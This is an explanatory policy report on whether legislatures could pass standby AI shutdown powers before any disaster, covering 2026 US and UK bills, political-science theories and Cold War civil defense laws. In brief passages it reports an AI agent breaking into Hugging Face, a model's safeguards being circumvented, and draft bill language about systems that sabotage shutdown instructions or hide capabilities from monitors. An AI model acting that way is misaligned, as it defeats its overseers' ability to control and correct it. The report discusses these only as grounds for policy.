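# Political feasibility of enacting AI emergency powers before any crisis

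## What standby emergency powers are

A standby emergency power is authority that a legislature grants by statute in advance, for use only when a stated condition arises. Governments keep such powers for wars, fuel shortages, epidemics and electricity grid failures. Once the condition arises, an official can issue orders that would normally be unlawful, without returning to the legislature for permission.

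Legislators in several countries are debating whether to create a standby emergency power for artificial intelligence. It would let an official issue a shutdown order, a binding government instruction to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or the data center that runs it. The orders would apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Supporters fear that such a system could escape its operators' control and do great damage before anyone stopped it, but many of the legislators whose votes they need doubt that the risk is real. Whether those legislators will act before a catastrophe depends largely on politics, and the history of older standby powers is directly relevant.

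Newspapers and campaigners tend to call all of this a "kill switch", a phrase that can mean either a technical mechanism or a legal power. A developer builds the mechanism to shut a system down or cut off its access to the internet. Giella (2026) uses the phrase this way in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The legal power lets a government order the shutdown. Two American bills of 2026 differ in whether they include that power. The AI Emergency Button Act, from the Republican senator John Kennedy, would have required developers to install a means for humans to shut their systems down. The AI Kill Switch Act, in the House of Representatives, would require developers to maintain such a means and would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

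### The parts of a standby power

A standby power can have six parts: a trigger, a decision-maker, a set of permitted orders, penalties for disobeying them, some form of review, and an expiry date. Much of the dispute over AI emergency powers is about what these parts should be. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be right. The sponsor's draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, illustrates most of the parts.

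The trigger is the event or official finding that activates the power. Drafters can tie it to harm, danger or behavior. The House draft uses the term "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes conduct that need not hurt anyone, such as a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down or hiding a capability from a monitor. In every case the official must find that an incident has already occurred, so a credible forecast of danger would not be enough for an order.

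The same draft gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block an order. Other statutes might give the decision to a president, a cabinet or the legislature itself. A single official can act quickly, which is also why a legislator who distrusts the administration in power is likely to examine this provision first.

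The U.S. House of Representatives draft lets the official order a company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), end or suspend users' access, or shut the system down. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must also preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and tell users, as far as it can, how the order affects them.

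The size of the penalties affects whether a company can afford to disobey. The House draft caps fines at $2 million a day for most breaches and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency section. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a company at the bottom of that range could owe a full year's revenue from the system after 25 days of defiance. The largest developers earn far more, so the same fine would be a smaller share of their revenue. The department would also have to offer a hearing before it fined anyone.

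Review lets someone other than the decision-maker check or undo an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Congress would receive a report on each order but would not vote on it.

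Emergency powers can expire through a sunset clause, which ends the law or the power itself on a set date unless the legislature renews it, or through a time limit on the emergency, which ends each particular use. The U.S. House of Representatives draft has neither. General American emergency law has the weaker of the two, a time limit on the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president's declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and successive presidents have renewed the Iran emergency of 1979 for more than four decades. Skeptical legislators often ask for a sunset clause, and that record is one reason they may want it to apply to the statute as well as the declaration.

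### Everyday rules, borrowed powers and crisis laws

Ordinary regulation requires a company to file reports, pass inspections or meet a standard whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the company bears the cost from the start. A standby power costs little until someone uses it, and opponents mostly object that it could be misused or used in error. A legislator can therefore consistently support one and oppose the other. Similarly, Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants mandatory monitoring safeguards but thinks talk of shutdown mechanisms is premature.

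In practice, dormant emergency powers are combined with duties that apply before any emergency. An order to switch off a system achieves nothing if the company has no reliable way to do it, and an official cannot respond to an incident that nobody reports. The House bill would therefore require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Legislators who call such a bill a mere precaution are describing only its dormant powers, since these duties would start with rules due 90 days after enactment.

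Officials who lack a standby power may also use one written for another field. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic, after a report that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Opponents of a new statute can cite the episode as proof that the government already has enough power, while supporters can argue that existing powers are poorly suited to the task, since a trade rule aimed at foreign nationals cut off every user.

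The remaining alternative is to legislate after a crisis begins, when legislatures can move very fast. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days, with most of it set to expire after two years. Officials had drafted much of that act years earlier for an influenza pandemic, which suggests a middle option of drafting a bill in advance and holding it until members will vote for it.

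Legislators who pass a law during a crisis know what they are legislating about, and few of them still doubt the risk. The drawback is the delay between the harm and the law. Even six days may be too long for a fast-moving software failure. The British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident with AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are set up to handle.

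### What "feasible" means

People who ask whether an AI shutdown law is politically feasible may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

*Can a bill pass at all?* This question concerns votes and procedure, regardless of the bill's timing or content. A power that only a landslide majority could enact is much less feasible than one that ordinary majorities have enacted many times.

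Whether a legislature would pass a shutdown law at all is a separate question from whether it would pass one before a disaster. A legislature might do so only in the week after a catastrophe. Laws passed after disasters, however quickly, are therefore weak evidence about whether one could pass beforehand.

Sponsors often win votes by narrowing a bill, which can leave the power too weak to use. A usable power lets an official act in time, against the systems that matter, with an order that the company can carry out and that is not cheaper to ignore. The House bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and its definition of an incident leaves out structured testing. The bill gained its publicity in July 2026, when an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points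 out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The secretary probably could not have issued an order over it.

Almost every emergency law follows some kind of alarm, so this report counts a law as passed with no triggering disaster if the enacting country had not yet suffered a large harm of the kind the power exists to stop. Threats, events abroad and near misses (incidents that could have caused grave harm but did not) do not disqualify a law. For example, a civil defense law meets the test if no enemy has bombed the country, even if its legislators have seen foreign cities bombed. An oil-rationing law fails the test if an embargo has already left the country's own filling stations without fuel.

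"Large" calls for judgment, but the House draft's threshold of ten deaths or $100 million is a sensible guide. By that standard, the Hugging Face breach was a near miss. The outages that hit American email, air travel and banking in November 2026 do not count either, if the government's account is right. Giella reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack behind them. An American shutdown law enacted at the end of 2026 would therefore still count as enacted before a crisis.

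Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The bill's text is dated 13 July, so this near miss almost certainly did not prompt the drafting, though it surely brought the bill more attention.

### How a bill becomes law in Washington

An American bill goes first to a committee in the chamber where it is introduced. Most bills go no further, because the committee's chair decides whether to hold a vote on them. If a House committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether and when the full House considers it, and a simple majority is enough to pass it. Control of the agenda therefore matters as much as the number of supporters. Lieu's election in November as chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber, could help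 the bill more than a few dozen new co-sponsors would.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate. Passage also takes a simple majority, but the Senate must first vote to end debate. This vote, called cloture, normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 opponents can stop a bill that most senators support. Senators can skip this process by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents that. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent in September 2026 (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), and Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Headlines that the Senate "blocked" the bill can mislead, because one senator's objection doesn't show how the other 98 would have voted.

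Both chambers must pass identical text, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. This hurdle matters more than usual now because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, and President Donald Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. Giella suggests that Trump might have to reconsider on AI, where support crosses party lines. Overriding a veto would still require many Republican votes.

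Sponsors often improve a bill's odds by attaching its text to one that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. The larger bill still needs cloture and a signature, but few members will vote against it over one section. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants the bill passed in the weeks before then. Otherwise, its supporters must reintroduce it and start again from committee.

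### How a majority changes things in Britain

A British bill passes through about as many stages. UK Parliament (2026) lists readings and a committee stage in the House of Commons, the same in the House of Lords, then consideration of amendments and Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The politics are quite different because the government usually commands a majority in the Commons, controls most of its timetable and writes most of the bills that pass. It needs no supermajority to end debate, and no president can veto its bills. The unelected Lords can amend a bill and can usually delay it for about a year, but they cannot ultimately block one that started in the Commons if the Commons insists.

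The government can use its Commons majority to block or add provisions in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a general law on the security of essential services. On 16 June 2026 the Commons voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required ministers to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment on AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, and left much of the detail to secondary legislation, the rules that ministers make later under an act. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the new clause as granting very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

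In Britain, whether a bill can pass depends mostly on whether ministers want it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in September that members of the Lords had urged ministers to take emergency powers, including an AI kill switch in the legal sense. A majority does not guarantee speed, however. The cyber bill's development has taken more than five years, according to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The bill has outlasted the science and technology department that sponsored it, which Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded in July, according to Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

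### The law in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not enacted a power to order an AI system shut down. Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in the last week of November. Kennedy's bill had not advanced since September. In Britain, the cyber bill was in its final stages in Parliament, and the Commons voted on the Lords' changes on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

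## Why legislators act, or do not act, before a disaster

Most theories of lawmaking would have predicted that Congress would reach December 2026 without a shutdown law. Legislatures rarely prepare for a harm that their own country has not suffered. Some political scientists attribute this to legislators' short attention, others to voters, to the companies that would bear the cost, or to the procedures that let a minority stop a bill. These explanations imply different remedies, so a bill's sponsor has reason to care which is right.

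### Waiting for a window

John Kingdon gave the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with officials and lobbyists in American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three "streams" that develop mostly separately. The problem stream consists of conditions officials have come to see as problems, and the policy stream consists of proposals specialists draft and refine. The politics stream includes elections, advocacy and changes in the public mood, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that an event as small as the appointment of a new judge can set it in motion. A proposal has a real chance only when the three streams meet, during a short period Kingdon called a policy window.

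Timing is hard because legislators often turn to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so a solution has to exist already (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Even when one does, most policy windows close unused. The AI bills of 2026 put a solution in the policy stream, and the November elections brought change to the politics stream. The problem stream is weaker because many members do not accept that there is a problem.

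Even legislators who notice a problem can disagree about what it is. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that Kingdon's framework is meant for issues that people can reasonably see in more than one way. For example, a legislator could call the Hugging Face breach a cybersecurity failure, a case of corporate carelessness or an early sign that companies are losing control of their systems, and only the last leads naturally to a shutdown power.

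Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies "focusing events", which draw attention to a problem, by comparing how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time, and either does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. Such events changed policy most where organized specialists were already pressing for a remedy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for instance, ended more than a decade of deadlock over liability for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

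Birkland's definition allows for near misses, so the theory does not strictly require a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach was sudden and public, and it suggested that worse incidents were possible. But it did not harm a large group of voters who could demand a law, which may be why the House bill got publicity but no committee vote.

### What voters reward

Legislators who want re-election have to ask whether voters will reward them for preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) studied this by matching the presidential vote in about 3,100 American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. The study separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It estimated how the vote for the president's party varied with each type of spending,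 controlling for disaster damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and national swings in each year.

Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Yet each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. These are averages, and the next project would probably yield less, because officials tend to fund the most urgent ones first. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

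Healy and Malhotra found that voters' response to disaster spending depended on who received the money. Voters rewarded payments to individuals but ignored relief that went to communities, such as grants for clearing debris. There was little evidence that impatience was the reason, since spending in the year before an election counted for about as much as spending over three years. Voters were also no more likely to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion over who deserved the credit does not explain their response to preparedness spending.

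This is discouraging for a shutdown power, which would not pay anyone. The data also qualify the theory of focusing events, because counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not detectably more preparedness money. Only exceptional disasters seem to lead to preventive measures.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that political scientists have drawn the wrong conclusion from these results. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When they asked the first group which kind of spending the government should prioritize, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. They also described imaginary governors seeking re-election, and stated that extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as raising it on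 relief.

Survey answers have no consequences for respondents, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on general-election ballots, a slightly higher rate than for all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but the result is hard to reconcile with a public that cares only about relief.

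Both findings can be true, because Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, while voters in Healy and Malhotra's counties had to find out for themselves, and few people hear about a levee that held. If lack of information is the obstacle, a sponsor can get credit for prevention by publicizing it, and a fight over an AI "kill switch" gets much more press than a levee. But the surveys covered storms and epidemics, which nearly everyone accepts as real dangers, so they are weaker evidence about AI, whose dangers many people doubt.

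In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and to vote on an imaginary dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. Respondents who had been through a disaster were no more favorable to preparedness than the rest. Support depended on how much a policy cost and how well it worked, to a similar degree among Democrats and Republicans. The sponsor of a shutdown power might therefore gain more support by explaining what it would cost and do than by describing the danger again.

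### Organized opponents and pivotal votes

A small group can defeat a popular bill if it cares more than the public does. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A shutdown power would put its costs on a handful of frontier developers and spread its benefits over everyone. Each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while few citizens would have reason to campaign for the bill. Wilson thought that laws of this kind pass when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or crisis to rouse public anger, as Ralph Nader did before Congress regulated car safety in 1966.

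A standby power fits this pattern less well than ordinary regulation, because a company has less to gain from fighting a law that may never affect it than from fighting annual inspections.

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel attributes legislative inaction to voting rules. If the 100 senators were ranked from most to least supportive of a shutdown law, the 51st would decide the outcome under simple majority rule. Because cloture requires 60 votes, the 60th senator decides instead, or the 67th if the president threatens a veto. Sponsors can weaken the bill until that senator prefers it to no law, but if that version is too weak to be worth passing, no law is enacted.

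Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that the laws that do pass usually have bipartisan majorities. The Democrats' victory in November gave them control of the agenda but left them short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster. Party totals also do not show which senator would cast the 60th vote. Krehbiel's theory works best when members line up from left to right, but support for AI shutdown laws crosses party lines. The theory fits postwar lawmaking fairly well, although the filibuster explains little before the 1970s because senators rarely used it then.

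David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999) weighs the difficulty for Congress of settling a policy itself against the risk of handing it to an official who might misuse it. In their study of major postwar laws, Congress gave the executive more discretion on technically complex subjects and less when the president belonged to the other party.

These two tendencies conflict in the case of AI. Congress could not judge a failing AI system hour by hour, so it has to give a shutdown power to someone else. But from January 2027 a Democratic Congress would be giving it to a Republican administration. The theory predicts that Congress would set tighter conditions on the power or give it to a body the president controls less, such as an independent commission. The House draft instead gives it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the president can dismiss.

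### One doubtful member's vote

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a member of Congress thinks there is a 2 percent chance of an AI emergency in the next ten years, and scores each possible result in points by how much it matters. An emergency power would avert 500 points of harm. Voting against a power that the country turned out to need would bring 100 points of blame. The member compares everyday rules, which cost companies money every year, with a standby power that would do companies 50 points of harm if an official used it.

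| Consideration | Everyday rules | Standby power |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted (2% of 500) | +10 | +10 |
| Blame avoided (2% of 100) | +2 | +2 |
| Cost to companies (certain; or 2% of 50) | −12 | −1 |
| Donor anger (certain) | −4 | −4 |
| Misuse (none; or 5% of 80) | 0 | −4 |
| Total | −4 | +3 |

The member opposes the everyday rules but supports the standby power, even though both avert the same harm. The standby power stays dormant until an emergency, and someone who thinks an emergency is very unlikely also thinks the companies will very probably never have to obey an order. The expected cost of orders therefore shrinks along with the expected benefit.

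The risk of misuse does not shrink in the same way, because an official can abuse a power when there is no emergency. If the member thought the chance of misuse was 10 percent instead of 5, the total would fall to −1 and the vote would change. A member with stronger doubts, who put the chance of an emergency at 1 percent, would support the power only if the chance of misuse were below about 2 percent. Doubt can also increase the fear of misuse, since a person who thinks real emergencies are almost impossible will expect most shutdown orders to be mistakes or pretexts.

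Sponsors usually respond by tightening the trigger, which can lower the member's total. If officials had to wait until serious harm had occurred, and the power then averted only 200 points instead of 500, the total would be only +1 even with no risk of misuse. Everyday duties can also lower the total. If maintaining a shutdown mechanism and reporting incidents cost companies 3 points in all, the standby power's original total of +3 would drop to zero.

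So far the example has assumed that the member's vote decides the result, which it rarely does. Averted harm, the cost of orders and misuse all depend on whether the bill passes, but donors and voters react to the vote itself. If the member had a one-in-fifty chance of deciding the result, the first three would add up to only 0.1 points, while blame and donor anger would still total −2. The member would then vote against a bill they wanted to pass.

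This gives sponsors another reason to put a shutdown power inside a larger bill, since few donors will hold one section against a member. Formal warnings also matter, because a "no" vote would be harder to defend after a disaster if an intelligence agency had told Congress about the danger beforehand. If such a warning raised the possible blame from 100 points to 300, the member would vote yes.

### The belief that nobody can stop AI

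Some legislators doubt that a government could restrain AI even if it were dangerous. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony and questions from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One theme Leach identified was that AI is inevitable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen."

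Leach argues that senators took this belief from the industry, whose representatives dominated the witness table. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that senators held the belief. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing, before Dally did at the third. Leach also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Blumenthal's remark was a forecast about politics. Weeks later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which suggests he had not given up on restraint.

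In the worked example, a skeptic would lower the 2 percent, while a fatalist would accept it and lower the 500 points to zero, believing that an order could not work and so would avert no harm. The standby power would then score −7. Evidence that AI is dangerous would not persuade a fatalist, but a demonstration that a company can reliably shut down its own system might. A member who believes AI is here to stay can still want a way to switch off one system in one data center.

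In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) shares the worry that restraint may become impossible and concludes that governments should act sooner. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett argues that governments can find the large data centers where leading models are trained, because training one can take 10,000 specialized chips or more. But a few chips can run the finished model, so once copies of a dangerous model have spread, governments would have to control small computers everywhere, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

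Barnett also expects the politics to get harder as people and businesses come to depend on AI and AI companies have more money to spend on lobbying and perhaps on AI-written propaganda. Rival countries may refuse inspections. Because there is no clear warning before a point of no return, Barnett recommends acting early, with measures such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report incidents and what their systems can do.

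The technical half of this argument is stronger than the political half. Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a dangerous model, but none of them is political. Barnett lists company influence as reversible and concedes that job losses or misuse could turn the public toward restraint. The proposed measures also aim to preserve the option of a worldwide halt, a much larger undertaking than a shutdown order to one company.

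However, Barnett's argument matters for the strategy of keeping a bill ready and waiting for a political opening to pass it. Waiting is sensible if the developer can still switch off the system involved in the first serious disaster. But if that system has already been copied onto thousands of machines, the law will pass quickly and achieve little. A doubter who cannot rule that out has some reason to act now, particularly if doing so has few downsides.

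### Laws that passed anyway

Congress has sometimes prepared for disasters in advance, although these theories, taken at face value, leave little room for it. It passed civil defense laws before any enemy had bombed an American city on the mainland, and in 2015 it gave the energy secretary emergency powers over the electricity grid in a bill that was mostly about highways. The grid power fits Krehbiel's theory well, because the larger bill attracted the necessary votes. Kingdon's theory can accommodate both cases, since an election or a change in the national mood can open a policy window without a disaster. This flexibility is also a weakness, because hardly any law could prove the theory wrong.

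Congress also acted in 1998 on the year 2000 computer problem, the feared failure of older software when the date changed. To encourage companies to share information about their readiness, it passed a law limiting their liability for what they disclosed. Legislators faced a fixed deadline, and the law gave companies something they wanted. AI emergencies have no set date, and the House bill offers developers no comparable benefit, though protection from lawsuits for obeying an order might serve as one.

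Healy and Malhotra describe exceptions to their findings. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, mainly in the state's Central Valley. Experts had called the valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that summer. Seeing that disaster led Californians to act before they had one of their own. An AI catastrophe abroad might likewise be enough to get an American law passed.

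Public concern after a disaster fades quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent called flood protection the top concern. The questions differed, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain. Disaster relief also does not always win votes. After Katrina, the government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94 billion, and the president's party then lost heavily in two elections.

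Publicity may keep voters aware of preparedness work for longer. In the late 1990s, a federal program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the Democratic share of the presidential vote held up 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways, but it supports the view that voters reward prevention when they notice it.

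### Questions that theory leaves open

None of these theories predicts whether a particular bill will pass. In Krehbiel's theory the 60th senator matters, but the theory doesn't explain whether that senator doubts the danger, fears misuse or worries about donors, and each objection would require a different amendment. Epstein and O'Halloran studied laws that had passed, so their results are better for predicting how much discretion a shutdown law would grant than whether one would pass.

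The research on voters has a similar limit. Healy and Malhotra counted events that caused at least $50,000 of damage, so their results cannot show how voters respond to near misses. By the ten-death or $100 million standard, AI has so far produced only near misses. Healy and Malhotra and their critics also studied government spending. A dormant legal power costs taxpayers very little, and voters might object to it for other reasons, such as distrust of the official who would hold it. The closest evidence on that point comes from earlier occasions when Congress gave presidents dormant powers that many members hoped nobody would ever use.

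## US civil defense and continuity-of-government laws

In the winter of 1950–51, Congress gave the president standby powers to use if the United States came under nuclear attack. Only one member of the House voted no. Over the following decades, Congress and the states passed more laws for catastrophes that had not occurred, mostly to keep governments working if a disaster killed their officials. These laws are good evidence that American legislators sometimes act before a crisis, but they passed under conditions that may not hold for an AI shutdown bill.

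### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

The federal government closed its wartime civil defense office in June 1945. According to the encyclopedia article *Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950*, it restarted a small program in March 1949 under the National Security Resources Board, which planned for wartime mobilization. The program had low priority. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), a history written for the federal disaster agency, reports that the official in charge felt he was not supposed to make "a big splash".

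On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, several years earlier than expected. John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, warned of an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and Senator Brian McMahon promised hearings. When the hearings opened in March 1950, mayors complained that Washington had told them nothing useful. Elmer Robinson of San Francisco said the only direct instruction in the federal literature was to "lick your wounds, nurse your injuries, and die". But the administration had no program to propose. Its new head of civil defense planning, Paul Larsen, warned that seeking absolute security could lead to a "garrison state", and the hearings ended without a bill.

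War broke out in Korea that June, and officials feared that a larger war would follow. The board produced a national plan by September, borrowing heavily from a 1948 report by a Defense Department office. Chinese troops entered the war in force in late November. Hearings on the civil defense bill began on 4 December, and the House passed it on 20 December with only Clare Hoffman of Michigan opposed. The Senate passed its version by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Truman signed the act on 12 January 1951.

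Yoshpe attributes the speed largely to the tension over Korea. McMahon doubted that Congress would have been considering the bill at all if the Soviet Union had not broken the American monopoly on the bomb. So it took two shocks, nine months apart, and neither did any damage on American soil. The 1948 report also mattered because the board could adapt it when the second shock came.

Members could vote for the act without agreeing to spend much, because it authorized spending but provided no money. The administration expected civil defense to cost $3.1 billion over three years, including $2.25 billion for shelters, and wanted the federal government to pay 54 percent. The act also placed responsibility "primarily" on the states and their cities, as senators such as Leverett Saltonstall, a former governor of Massachusetts, had wanted. No industry had to change what it did. Representative Dewey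 Short called the bill a "leap in the dark", and Yoshpe had the impression that many members saw civil defense as a necessary evil that might prove temporary.

Congress showed its doubts when the agency asked for money. In March 1951 Truman requested $403 million, including $250 million for shelters. Congress provided $31.75 million, none of it for shelters. Over its eight years, the agency received about a fifth of what Truman and Dwight Eisenhower recommended. Yoshpe wrote for the agency's successor and plainly thought the program deserved more money, but the budget figures support his complaint. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes American civil defense as mostly a reaction to outside events, with little careful planning.

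Legislators who doubt a danger can vote for a law and later underfund it. A shutdown power for AI would need engineers who understand the systems and officials who can receive reports at night, and Congress would have to fund both every year. Without that funding, the government might have the legal authority to shut down a system but lack the people to do it.

### Title III and its expiry date

Title III of the act contained the standby powers. As enacted, they applied only during a state of civil defense emergency (U.S. Congress, 1951). The president could proclaim one, or Congress could declare one by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers without the president's signature. Either had to find that an attack had occurred or was "anticipated" and that national safety required the powers. The president could also activate them for a single area, and either the president or Congress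 could end the emergency.

Once an emergency existed, the civil defense administrator could take over buildings and supplies without following the usual procurement laws. The administrator could also direct other agencies' relief work, reimburse states that helped each other, and give money to injured civilians. The federal government was immune from lawsuits over resulting deaths or damage. Owners of the property taken kept their right to compensation, and an owner who rejected the government's offer would receive 75 percent of it promptly and could sue for more. The administrator had to report to Congress every quarter on the agency's actions.

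The trigger was broader than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, since a forecast of attack was enough to activate the powers. Congress accepted this partly because it could start or stop an emergency without the president's consent. That arrangement would not work today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot override executive decisions through resolutions that the president has no chance to veto.

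Some members were still uneasy about such sweeping powers. Yoshpe reports that the drafters calmed them by putting the powers in a separate title and specifying when they would apply. Congress also set the title to expire on 30 June 1954, so a doubtful member could vote yes knowing that the question would come back in three and a half years.

Congress renewed Title III for four years at a time in 1954, 1958, 1962, 1966 and 1970, according to the notes in the United States Code's *Civil Defense* (2014). No president or Congress ever declared a civil defense emergency, even during the Cuban missile crisis, which came four months after the 1962 renewal. Title III lapsed on 30 June 1974, while a Senate committee was investigating how many emergency powers presidents had accumulated. The rest of the act stayed in force for another twenty years.

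Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress gives less discretion to a president of the other party. The enactment of Title III fits that finding, since Democrats controlled both chambers in 1950 and gave the powers to a Democratic president. But Democratic Congresses also renewed the powers for two Republicans, Eisenhower in 1958 and Richard Nixon in 1970. Divided government therefore need not stop Congress from renewing a standby power that nobody has abused, but creating a new one for an administration that the majority distrusts is harder.

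### Detention camps on standby

Three months before the civil defense vote, the same Congress had created a far more dangerous standby power. Title II of the Internal Security Act of 1950, also called the Emergency Detention Act, applied if the president declared an internal security emergency because of war, invasion or an insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy. The attorney general could then detain anyone he had reasonable grounds to believe would "probably" commit espionage or sabotage. Detainees could appeal to a review board, but the attorney general could withhold evidence from them, and the board had no deadline to decide.

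*Japanese Americans and the Internal Security Act of 1950* (Austin, 2013) traces the idea of emergency detention to six liberal Democratic senators, including Hubert Humphrey and Paul Douglas. They were responding to Senator Patrick McCarran's bill requiring Communist organizations to register with the government, and they did not want to look weaker on communism. They modeled their proposal on the wartime incarceration of Japanese Americans, which they thought they had improved by adding individual hearings. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Repeal of Title II of the Internal Security Act of 1950*, supporters hoped that emergency detention would replace registration, but Congress combined the two.

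Truman vetoed the act on 22 September 1950. His party held 263 of the 435 House seats, according to ProQuest's *81st Congress*, but the House overrode him the same day by 286 to 48. The Senate followed by 57 to 10 after an all-night session. The six senators who wrote the detention plan all voted to sustain the veto. They had proposed detention powers that would lie dormant until an emergency as a substitute for the act's registration requirements, but the final act included both.

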